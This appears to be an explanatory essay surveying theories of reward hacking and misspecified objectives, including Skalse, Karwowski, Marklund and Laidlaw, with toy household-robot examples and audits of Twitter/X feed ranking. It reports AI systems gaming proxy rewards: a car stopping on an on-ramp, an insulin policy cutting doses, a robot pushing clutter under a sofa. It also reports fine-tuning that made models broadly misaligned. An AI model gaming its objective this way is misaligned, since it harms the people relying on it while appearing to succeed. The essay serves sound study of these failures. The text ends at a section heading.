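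The synthetic documents also covered the situations in the main questions, so the models may have partly learned the answers. The textbook questions are some evidence against this, because the aligned examples cut misaligned choices on them from 40 to 6 per cent. But in a related experiment, broader material (stories about kind and steadfast AI characters) had much less effect than documents about the specific dilemmas.

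To check the questions, Tice and colleagues gave them to GPT-5.2, a far more capable model from OpenAI. It chose the misaligned action less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 per cent of the time when told to say what a misaligned AI would choose. They take this as a sign that the questions measure obvious misalignment. The result also shows that one set of parameters can produce nearly any score, depending on which character the prompt specifies, as the simulator view predicts. The test measures what a model predicts "an AI" will do, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't carry out most of the plans it picks.

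Good answers also gave little protection against later training. When the researchers tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, each began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Because pretraining is expensive, they trained only one model of each kind, so the error bars reflect variation between prompt wordings, not between training runs. Chance variation between runs could more easily explain a difference of 6 points, such as 45 against 51 per cent, than one of 36.

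### Neutral relative to what?

"Untuned" describes only a model's training history. In the experiment, four untuned models with the same loss behaved very differently, so an untuned model need not be neutral. Filtering out text about AI didn't produce a neutral model either. The model trained on almost no such text chose the aligned action about two-thirds of the time, so it must have learned some expectations from the rest of its training data.

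A predictor might still be neutral in the sense of Fornasiere and colleagues, who judge neutrality relative to the training data. By their account, a classifier trained to match its data has no preference, but one trained with a loss that counts one class double does. If half the examples belong to that class, the extra weight raises the best predicted probability for it from 1/2 to 2/3. But a designer can get the same classifier by leaving the loss alone and putting each example of that class into the data twice. The classifier then counts as neutral because it matches its data, although its predictions are the same.

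The synthetic documents also worked by changing the proportions of the corpus without changing the loss. The proportions of every corpus result from people's decisions about what to write, collect and filter. A corpus of uniformly random tokens would favour nothing, but a model trained on it would learn only to give every token the same probability, making it another uniform random policy.

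## What do the theories of misspecified objectives compare against?

Every candidate so far has some kind of objective, so anyone who says that a misspecified objective is worse than none has to choose what to compare it with. Four mathematical theories use different baselines: the initial state of the world, every other policy, the policy at the start of training, and a pair of baselines that contain no information about what the designer wants.

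### The initial state

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about. More of any attribute is always better, but all of them draw on limited resources. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot increases it as much as it can. The baseline is the person's utility before the robot acts.

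Their example is a website that ranks content. A version with only two attributes, ad revenue x and community well-being y, is enough to show the mechanism. Let the person's utility and the limit on resources be

$$U(x,y)=-2^{-x}-2^{-y},\qquad x+y\le 0.$$

Zero is just a reference level for each attribute. Each extra point of an attribute is worth half as much as the point before. The site starts with revenue at −1 and well-being at 1, which uses up the resources. If the proxy counts only revenue, the robot can raise the proxy only by lowering well-being.

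| Revenue | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | −2.5 |
| 3 | −3 | −8.1 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,024 |

The person gains from the first point of revenue, because it is worth more than the well-being lost to produce it. The second point cancels that gain, and any further increase leaves the person worse off than at the start. The robot keeps lowering well-being without end, because the proxy doesn't include well-being and reducing it a little always allows a little more revenue.

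If well-being has a minimum, the robot stops there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever the robot settles in some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. But with a minimum of −0.5, the site would still end at a utility of −2.1, which is better than where it began. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which utility ends up below any chosen level. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to states that are either impossible or undesirable, and the minimum of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough.

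Their illustration is milder than the theorem. It has four attributes, utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If the proxy is the sum of two attributes, the robot ends with 7.07 of each and none of the other two, since going below zero would use up resources too. The total is then 14.1 out of a possible 20, which is a loss for a site that started at 16 but a gain for one that started at 12.

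In this model, the person can't change the world without the robot, and a robot that is switched off changes nothing, so the initial state and the result of doing nothing are the same. On the sushi belt in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the two differed because the belt moved by itself. If the site's well-being were already declining, comparing with the initial state would count that decline against the robot.

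The theorem also assumes a fixed proxy that the robot pursues to the limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a robot that wastes no resources does some good at first if its proxy includes the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. In the two-attribute example, revenue is the right proxy until both attributes reach zero, when the person should change the proxy or switch the robot off.

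### Every pair of policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use no baseline. They ask whether there is any way to raise the proxy return that lowers the true return. Two rewards are *hackable* if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is not hackable. It omits only the kitchen, and gaining a rewarded room is always worth at least as much to the owner as losing the kitchen.

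The second proxy also fails once the robot can choose its actions at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 under both the proxy and the owner's true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every time earns 0 under the proxy but 1 under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. If the robot may use any policy, including randomized ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy collects it, and these frequencies can be changed slightly in any direction. Cleaning the attic 0.5 times more and the kitchen one time less, on average, raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 0.5. A similar change exists for any two rewards that differ in more than scale.

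Looking only at policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help, because these also leave room for small changes in every direction. But if the robot has a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. It counts pairs of policies that training would never compare. A robot that learns to wash dishes has a hackable reward if some other policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though the robot is very unlikely to find that policy. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) has a similar limitation. It proves that any misspecification, however small, allows some catastrophic proxy, but it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one.

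We also can't tell from a proxy's hackability whether the robot is worse than one with no objective. In the house, every policy is worth at least zero and leaving every room dirty is worth exactly zero, so a robot with a hackable proxy can't do worse there than one that does nothing.

### What a constant reward leaves open

If a proxy gives every policy the same return, the first inequality in the definition never holds. A constant reward is therefore unhackable with respect to any true reward, and by this test it is as safe as a perfect specification. Skalse and colleagues regard the case as trivial and set it aside, but it is the closest their theory comes to a system with no objective.

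A robot can do harm even when its reward is unhackable. If a robot with a constant reward goes from cleaning three rooms to cleaning none, its owner loses 3 points, but this doesn't count as hacking because the robot's reward didn't increase.

Since every policy is optimal, a *tie-breaking* rule determines what the robot does. A planner that keeps the first of the best options will do whatever the programmer listed first. A planner that chooses randomly among the best options will act at random. A learner that follows the gradient will keep its starting policy, because the gradient is zero. Many ordinary proxies also leave some behaviour to the tie-breaking rule. The attic proxy determines only what happens in the attic, so a robot that maximises it could clean one, two or three rooms.

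An *arbitrary* objective, by contrast, ranks outcomes. Suppose someone draws a random number for each room, positive or negative with equal probability, and gets 0.3 for the attic, −0.8 for the bedroom and 0.5 for the kitchen. A robot that maximises this reward will clean the attic and the kitchen. If the attic door sticks, the robot will try to get it open, whereas a robot with a constant reward has no reason to.

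In this house, a robot with an arbitrary reward does as well on average as one that picks a combination of rooms to clean at random. Either robot cleans each room with probability one half, so the owner can expect 1.5 clean rooms. An arbitrary objective does more harm than random action only if some bad outcomes are hard to reach by chance but within reach of a competent agent.

### The path from a starting policy

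Training on a hackable proxy might still increase true reward for most of training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) therefore examines how true reward changes over the course of training. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the paper's version, true reward first rises with the proxy and then falls.

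A policy's *occupancy measure* η lists how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The expected return, J = η·R, is the sum of each frequency multiplied by its reward. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a shape with flat sides and corners, and each reward function is an arrow pointing in the direction in which return rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow, after both are projected onto the space that the policies occupy, measures how much the two rewards differ. At an angle of zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

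Inside the shape, training can move straight along the proxy's arrow. If the angle between that arrow and the true reward's arrow is less than 90 degrees, true reward rises too. When the path reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and follow that side, and from then on true reward may fall.

A simplified case in two dimensions shows why. A robot has four hours to clean an office. A large room takes two hours and a small room takes one, so if the robot cleans x large rooms and y small rooms on average, then 2x + y ≤ 4. The owner values every room equally, so the true reward is x + y, but the proxy counts only large rooms. The angle between the two rewards is 45 degrees.

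Suppose the robot's first policy cleans 0.5 large rooms and 1 small one, for a true reward of 1.5. Training first makes the robot use its idle time to clean more large rooms, until it cleans 1.5 large rooms and 1 small one, for a true reward of 2.5. No idle time is left, so for each additional large room the robot must clean two fewer small ones. Training ends with 2 large rooms, no small ones and a true reward of 2.

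The turn is harmful when the true reward and the perpendicular to the side lie in the same direction from the proxy, and the true reward is at the larger angle. Here the true reward is 45 degrees from the proxy and the perpendicular is 27 degrees from it. If the small rooms took two hours and the large ones took one, the perpendicular would be 63 degrees from the proxy. Giving up a small room would then free enough time for two large ones, and true reward would keep rising.

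In the example, true reward falls by 0.5 from its peak but ends at 2, still above its starting value of 1.5. If the robot had started with 1 large room and 1.5 small ones, the same proxy would have raised true reward from 2.5 to 2.75 and then lowered it to 2, leaving the owner worse off than before training. Karwowski and colleagues measure the fall from the peak, so their method doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

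True reward fell from its peak in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 experiments in small simulated worlds, which used randomly generated true rewards and proxies at various distances from them. Training started from the uniform random policy, which is the result of zero optimisation in this set-up, but the figure doesn't measure how often the final policy was worse than that starting policy.

The geometry suggests when to stop. If the designer knows that the angle is at most θ, training is safe as long as the proxy rises fast enough for the distance moved:

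$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}\;\ge\;\sin\theta\,\lVert R_1\rVert,$$

where R₁ is the projected proxy. In the office, the proxy rises by 1 per unit of distance before the turn and by 0.45 after it. With θ at 45 degrees the limit is 0.71, so the rule stops training at the turn, where true reward is highest.

But the rule has to allow for every true reward within 45 degrees, including x − y, which would suit an owner who wants the small rooms left alone. For that owner, stopping at the turn gives 0.5 and carrying on gives 2. In the experiments, early stopping always prevented the fall but lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the environment.

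Readers commenting on the blog version of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* disputed how well this picture fits real failures. One pointed out that if a proxy is within ε of the true value everywhere, maximising it can lose at most 2ε of that value. On this view, the serious failures occur when a proxy stops being even roughly right, as when the British offered a bounty for dead snakes and people began to farm snakes. One of the paper's authors replied that the angle gives every situation and action equal weight. The bounty and its purpose seemed close only because nobody had yet started a farm, and the angle between them might have been large from the beginning. That answers the objection, but it also means that a designer can't estimate the angle from ordinary behaviour alone.

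### Two baselines without information

Marklund and colleagues, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, set out to separate disappointing results from disastrous ones, and for this they need two points of comparison. They treat the environment ρ and the true reward r as uncertain. Their first baseline is the best that a policy can do on average if nobody has adapted it to either:

$$V_0=\sup_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid\pi)\,r(o)\Big],$$

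where ρ(o | π) is the probability that policy π leads to outcome o. They call this the *contemporary value*. The second baseline, the *primordial value*, belongs to an agent that knows its environment but maximises an uninformed reward r′:

$$\overline V=\max_{r'}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid\pi_{\rho,r'})\,r(o)\Big].$$

π with the subscripts ρ and r′ is the policy that earns the most r′ in environment ρ. The first baseline roughly represents having no objective, and the second having an arbitrary one. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two baselines.

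They explain the gap with a humanoid robot. If an untrained network controls its joints, the robot will fall over and lie there. If a superintelligent robot maximises the output of a random network that takes the robot's camera images as input, it may rearrange the world to produce whatever images score highest.

The gap exists because many policies can lead to the same few harmless outcomes. Suppose the robot has 1,000 policies, of which 990 leave it on the floor and the other ten lead to ten different disasters. A random policy is harmless 99 per cent of the time. An agent that ranks the eleven outcomes at random and brings about the top one will leave the robot on the floor only one time in eleven.

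### How ties create the gap

A constant reward carries no information, so it qualifies as an uninformed reward. If it also led to an uninformed policy, there would be no gap. Marklund and colleagues avoid this with a tie-breaking rule. When several policies earn the same reward, their agent goes down a fixed list of all possible distributions over outcomes and picks the first one it can bring about.

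The effect is easiest to see in a toy model from the same paper, in which each policy is more likely to be safe than each outcome, say 90 per cent against 1 per cent. Under a constant reward, the agent steers towards the first attainable outcome on the list, which is safe 1 per cent of the time. If the rule instead picked the first policy on a list of policies, the agent would behave the same way in every environment and be safe 90 per cent of the time. The best uninformed reward would then do at least as well as an uninformed policy, and the gap would disappear.

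In this theory, an agent with a constant reward still has an objective, an arbitrary one that it gets from the list. That may be a fair model of some planners, but a learner that follows a gradient would not change.

### How much must a safe reward specify?

The main theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and maximises a proxy r̂. If such an agent is to reach the safety threshold V†, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

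$$I(r;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\overline V+\tfrac{1}{2}\overline\sigma)\big).$$

Bern(p) is a coin that lands heads with probability p, and σ̄ measures how much true reward varies when the agent maximises the best uninformed reward. The divergence on the right is large when an uninformed reward rarely leads to a good outcome. It grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome.

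The fraction in front can make the total much larger. Here p_att(o) is the probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about outcome o. If that probability is one in a million for every outcome, a designer who describes a single safe outcome has almost certainly described one the agent can't reach, and would need to list about a million safe outcomes to expect one that it can.

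Nobody has measured the numbers that determine whether the requirement is prohibitive. With a threshold of 0.5, an uninformed level of 0.01 and attainability of one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, one outcome might take terabytes to specify and the list might need millions or billions of entries.

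The theorem also assumes that knowing the true reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of any other, but a person who objects to one blackout will object to most others. A second version of the theorem sorts outcomes into groups with the same reward, which leaves only one outcome per group to specify. Marklund and colleagues argue that this might not help much, because similar outcomes may all be unreachable at the same time. But if some broad group, such as "nothing important has changed", is nearly always reachable, the factor in front falls to about 1.

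A less capable agent can do better than either baseline. In another theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, the agent chooses a distribution P over policies that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\text{proxy return}]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0),$$

where P₀ is an even spread over the best uninformed policies and λ is the optimisation pressure. Suppose that P₀ covers 1,000 policies. Of these, 500 earn 1 under both rewards, 499 earn 0 under both, and one earns 2 under the proxy and −1 in truth. Each policy's weight is then multiplied by e raised to λ times its proxy return.

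| Pressure λ | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.11 |
| 10 | −0.96 |

Moderate pressure shifts weight from the useless policies to the good ones while the harmful policy remains rare, but strong pressure shifts most of the weight to the harmful policy. According to the theorem, some proxy and some level of pressure beat the contemporary value however few bits the designer can convey, provided that the uninformed policies aren't all equally good in practice. The theorem doesn't specify how much pressure to apply, and the improvement may be tiny.

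### Is random behaviour harmless?

The theory depends on the contemporary value being high, and Marklund and colleagues assume that it is. Their toy model assumes that policies are more likely to be safe than outcomes are. For the general case, they suggest thinking of the contemporary value as what a randomly initialised network would achieve, reasoning that a system without knowledge can't do anything very bad.

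That isn't true of every environment. Take the program that picks from ten commands, one of which deletes everything, and suppose nobody knows which. It has a 12 per cent chance of avoiding the deletion if it draws a command at random 20 times, but a 90 per cent chance if it picks one command and repeats it. Both policies are uninformed, but the contemporary value is defined by the best uninformed policy, so here it is a poor guide to the results of random behaviour.

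Marklund and colleagues' example of an electricity company relies on competent people, rather than randomness, to keep the agent harmless. The paper defines the contemporary value as the value of running the grid "under current human-managed practices". People run the grid and review the coding agent's work, and an agent that acts at random is unlikely to write a change they would accept. These people can formally count as part of the environment, but then the baseline measures how well they manage without the agent. An agent that threw switches on the grid at random, with nobody checking, could do far worse.

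In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) replace both baselines with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. They reject random action as a substitute because its effects vary too much between environments. In the building game Minecraft, an agent acting at random would hardly affect an existing city, but in other environments it could destroy everything.

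They also call their earlier use of an unrelated goal "problematic", because it depends on what an agent with such a goal would actually achieve. The replacement, *orthogonal value*, involves no agent. It is the value of a course of events drawn from the simplest possible probability distribution, without regard to what anyone wants. In Minecraft, this might mean filling every cell with a random block, or with air. Performance V is then catastrophic to degree η if

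$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\varnothing},$$

where V^⊥ is the orthogonal value and V^∅ is the value with no agent. In a gridworld where people gradually move towards a good state, Marklund and colleagues calculate values of 0 and about 7.8, so an agent that achieves 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree one half.

The new definition doesn't assume that random action is safe or that an arbitrary objective is dangerous. It leaves as a separate question whether a capable agent with a misspecified objective would push the world that far down the scale. The earlier paper had partly answered that question through its choice of baselines.

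## How does the choice of baseline change the verdict?

The four theories compare misspecified objectives with different baselines, and a small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a household robot can take one of four actions in an untidy room, and its owner has given it a proxy reward based on how clear the floor looks.

| Action | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
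| Tidy up | 2 | 4 |
| Shortcut (push everything under the sofa) | 3 | −1 |
| Smash the vase and kick the pieces aside | 1 | −11 |

The shortcut has the highest proxy reward, so a robot that maximises the proxy takes it every time, and the owner gets −1.

### One robot, several verdicts

The proxy is better than no objective if "no objective" means acting at random, and worse if it means waiting or copying people. The shortcut gives the owner −1 point. A robot that picks one of the four actions uniformly at random gives the owner (0 + 4 − 1 − 11)/4 = −2 on average, so the shortcut is better by 1 point. A robot that only waits gives the owner 0, so the shortcut is worse by 1 point. A robot that imitates people who tidy 50 per cent of the time, wait 40 per cent and take the shortcut 10 per cent gives the owner 0.5 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 on average, so the shortcut is worse by 2.9 points.

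As before, the average for random action depends on how the actions are listed. If the robot's control panel has six separate "wait" buttons, a robot that presses buttons at random earns −8/9 on average, and the shortcut now does worse than random action. With k wait buttons the random average is −8/(k + 3), so the verdict changes at five wait buttons. The other two baselines don't change, because waiting is worth 0 whichever button causes it and the imitator copies what people do in the room.

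### A definition built on a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues put the baseline into the definition of reward hacking. They start from a *reference policy* (they call it the base policy), which represents ordinary or existing behaviour. A policy π that someone has optimised for the proxy R̃ is reward hacking if

$$\text{corr}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\tilde R,\,R)=r>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R).$$

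The first condition is that the proxy and the true reward R are positively correlated over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. This excludes proxies that nobody would propose, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Designers choose a proxy because it seems to work for the behaviour they have in mind, and the correlation measures whether it does. The second condition is that the optimised policy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

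Under the imitator, the average proxy reward is 1.3 and the average true reward is 1.9. Their covariance is 1.23 and their standard deviations are 1.10 and 2.12, so the correlation is 1.23/(1.10 × 2.12) = 0.53. The correlation is positive because people mostly tidy or wait, and the proxy ranks those two correctly. The shortcut's true reward is below 1.9, so both conditions hold and the robot is reward hacking.

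When the robot acts uniformly at random, the correlation is lower, about 0.24, because the robot smashes the vase as often as it tidies. The correlation is still positive, but the shortcut earns more than −2, so this isn't reward hacking.

Adding wait buttons doesn't reverse that answer, because it also changes the correlation. With six buttons the correlation is about −0.02, so the proxy no longer qualifies as a proxy. With these numbers, the correlation happens to reach zero at five buttons, exactly where the shortcut stops beating random action, so no number of wait buttons makes the robot a reward hacker relative to random action.

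Waiting can't serve as the reference policy here, because if the robot always waits, neither reward varies and the correlation is zero divided by zero. The definition needs a reference policy that does enough different things to show whether the proxy tracks what the owner wants.

### Traffic, lockdowns, insulin and chatbots

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in simulations where earlier researchers had already seen proxies fail. In the traffic task, a few autonomous cars share a motorway and its on-ramp with simulated human drivers. The true reward favours short commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. The two correlate when the cars drive as humans do. But the car optimised for the proxy stopped on the ramp for good. Motorway traffic moved faster because it didn't have to let anyone in, while the cars behind the stopped one never arrived.

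In the pandemic task, a policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political downsides. In the blood-glucose task, a policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, while the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. In the language-model task, the proxy is a small model trained on human preferences that scores the responses, and a model more than a hundred times larger stands in for the true reward.

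Each reference policy imitates sensible behavior. The traffic policy learned from a standard model of human driving, and the glucose policy learned from a controller that the simulator's designers had tuned. The pandemic policy learned from handwritten strategies and strategies that governments had used. The language model's reference policy was a version fine-tuned on example responses.

| Task (true reward, higher is better) | Reference policy | Optimised for the proxy | Optimised with a penalty | Trained on the true reward |
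|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |

The figures are medians of five runs. In all four tasks, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and optimising the proxy left the true reward far below the reference policy's. All four therefore meet the definition of reward hacking.

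The same policies could have looked much better if they had been compared with doing nothing, because the proxy in both tasks favours inaction. A car that does nothing stands still, which was the failure on the ramp. The cheapest insulin treatment is none, which would be dangerous for this patient. Nobody ran this comparison, but it would probably have shown little harm, which suggests that inaction is a poor baseline where people depend on the system to act.

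### Staying close to the reference policy

The "penalty" column shows a remedy that follows from the definition. The proxy is trustworthy where the reference policy goes, so the optimised policy should not stray far from there. Laidlaw and colleagues maximise

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)},\qquad \lambda=\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

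Here μ is a policy's occupancy measure, the same list of frequencies that Karwowski and colleagues used, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. Dividing by μ_ref makes the penalty large for behaviour that is rare under the reference policy and infinite for behaviour that never occurs under it. The penalty can be weaker when the correlation is stronger. Researchers call this kind of penalty *regularisation* towards the reference policy.

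With the imitator as reference, λ is about 0.93. The best policy for the penalised objective tidies 76 per cent of the time and takes the shortcut 24 per cent. It never smashes the vase, because the imitator never does. The owner gets about 2.8, compared with 1.9 from the imitator and −1 from the robot with no penalty. The theorem behind the method guarantees a gain over the imitator of at least 0.5 in this case, and the actual gain is 0.9.

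With the uniform random policy as reference, λ is about 1.08. The best policy now tidies 33 per cent of the time, takes the shortcut 51 per cent and smashes the vase 16 per cent. The owner gets −0.91, which is better than −2, as the theorem guarantees, but worse than waiting and hardly better than using no penalty. This is because the penalty preserves whatever the reference policy does often, and a random robot often smashes the vase.

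Laidlaw and colleagues make the same point formally. If the reference policy is within some distance of the best possible, and the penalised proxy hasn't fallen, the result is within that distance too. When the reference is poor, this gives no assurance that the result will be close to the best. They also prove that in some tasks the penalised objective can't rise above its starting value, even though a policy exists that beats the reference on both rewards using only actions the reference sometimes takes. If the robot could call a cleaner, which would be worth 10 to the owner, it would never do so under the penalty unless the imitator had sometimes done it.

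The table partly fits this account. In the traffic task, the penalised policy closed about 84 per cent of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. It closed 86 per cent in the blood glucose task, but only 16 per cent in the pandemic task. Perhaps the strategies that governments used were too far from the best ones, though nobody has tested this by changing the reference policy.

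The choice of distance measure also affects the verdict. Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the *actions* a policy chooses in each situation. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the reference by that measure, but the small reductions add up and the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. The occupancy measure includes the glucose levels the patient reaches, so it reflects the change. With penalties on actions alone, the best true rewards in the glucose task were −73.4 thousand and −74.8 thousand, no better than the reference. For a chatbot that gives one reply per prompt, the two kinds of distance are the same.

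There are two reasons to be careful with the good results. First, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best of several penalty strengths by looking at the true reward. A designer who can't see the true reward could easily miss the right setting, and in traffic, a penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave −54 thousand, nearly as bad as no penalty. Second, the language-model result is small. Another model picked the penalised model's responses over the reference's 52.8 per cent of the time. The large model that stood in for the true reward is also a proxy, though a better one, because it could be exploited with enough optimisation.

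### What later researchers changed

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the definition but seek a stronger guarantee. Because correlation with the proxy doesn't determine the true reward, they consider every reward with the right correlation and look for the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

In the robot's case, only two sets of values are possible for the three actions that the imitator takes. One is the actual owner's. The other puts the shortcut at about 8.3, and tidying and waiting at about 1.2 each. Under either set, the imitator earns 1.9 on average, with the same spread and the same correlation of 0.53. A robot that tidies 77 per cent of the time and takes the shortcut 23 per cent earns 2.85 under either set, and no other mixture guarantees as much. This is why a penalty based on correlation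 can't establish that the robot should only tidy, which would require asking the owner about the shortcut.

The correlation gives no information about actions that the reference policy never takes. Liu and colleagues treat the worst-case reward for those actions as arbitrarily bad, which rules out both the vase and the cleaner.

Liu and colleagues trained policies on the same four tasks and a gridworld, and got better worst-case returns than the original method, with competitive true rewards. The better worst-case returns aren't surprising, since they trained for the worst case directly. Their more useful finding is that the original method's policies sometimes did things the reference policy never does, because the network that estimates the distance from the reference had too little training to detect them. More training reduced the problem in the traffic task, where it was visible. The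 new method still needs a value for the correlation, and they say there is no principled way to choose one. They tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case return.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use the reference policy differently, for tasks where no good one exists. Their method optimises the proxy, shows people the resulting policy's behaviour alongside that of a mediocre reference policy, and asks which they prefer. It then learns a correction to the proxy and repeats the process. Where the proxy's ranking differs from the person's preference, the correction mainly lowers the reward for the behaviour the person disliked.

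Suppose the household robot's reference policy is to wait. The owner compares the shortcut with waiting and prefers waiting, so the method lowers the shortcut's proxy reward from 3. Once that reward falls below 2, the robot tidies instead. The owner prefers tidying to waiting, so the repair is finished. The proxy still gives smashing the vase a reward of 1, which is far too high, but the robot has no reason to choose it.

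The owner now gets 4 rather than 2.8, even though the reference policy is worth 0 instead of 1.9. A poor reference is enough here because the robot doesn't have to stay near it. However, the method needs someone to answer questions. In the experiments, a program with access to the true reward answered them, so it is less clear how well the method would work with people.

### A field case: ranking tweets

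Social media companies have to choose a baseline when they decide whether a ranking algorithm serves their users. Twitter ranked posts by the *engagement* it expected from each user. In April 2023 its algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or spending at least two minutes on a tweet. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared this ranking with a feed of the newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets from each feed for each of 806 American users, mixed them together and asked the user about every one.

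Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger than those in the newest-first feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17. When users were also asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, they slightly preferred the engagement feed overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but preferred the newest-first feed for political tweets, by 0.18.

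If the true reward is what users say they want, then under the definition's second condition, the algorithm hacked its proxy on political tweets but not on tweets overall. The audit covered about twenty tweets per person at one moment, so it can't show what either feed does over months.

The newest-first feed is a reasonable comparison because users could switch to it, which Milli and colleagues give as a reason for choosing it in their 2023 preprint. But it still ranks posts by time, which favours accounts that post often. If someone follows 50 accounts, and one posts 49 times a day while the others post once each, that one account fills half the feed, even if nobody wanted it to. The engagement algorithm also affects the newest-first feed indirectly, since people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. Milli and colleagues point out that their comparison leaves this influence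 out.

They also built a feed from the ten tweets that each user rated highest among the twenty or so collected from the other two feeds, so neither of those feeds could beat it on users' ratings. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Someone who cares most about political hostility might not accept users' ratings as the true reward.

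A later audit of the same platform, now called X, used a different baseline. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as caring or tradition. They compared each user's answers with the values expressed by the accounts that user followed, and with the values that made the algorithm more likely to promote a post. Users' stated values had an average rank correlation of 0.302 with those of the accounts they followed and −0.150 with those the algorithm promoted.

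The negative figure describes how ranking changes the mix of available posts, not whether the feed as a whole opposes its users' values. If 40 per cent of the available posts expressed caring and 10 per cent tradition, and ranking changed this to 35 and 15, the change would go against a user who values caring, though the feed would still contain more posts expressing caring than tradition. Epstein and colleagues suspect that the negative figure comes from replies, because people often reply to posts they disagree with, and a predicted reply has up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like in the published weights. They add that this explanation still needs a causal test.

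The verdict can even depend on which feed a person starts from. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the newest-first feed moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off for people who had been using the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect.

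Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference by whom people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after it was turned off. This seems plausible, but the two groups were also different kinds of people. The algorithmic feed was the default, so most of the 24 per cent who started on newest-first had presumably chosen it deliberately.

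### Which comparison suits which decision?

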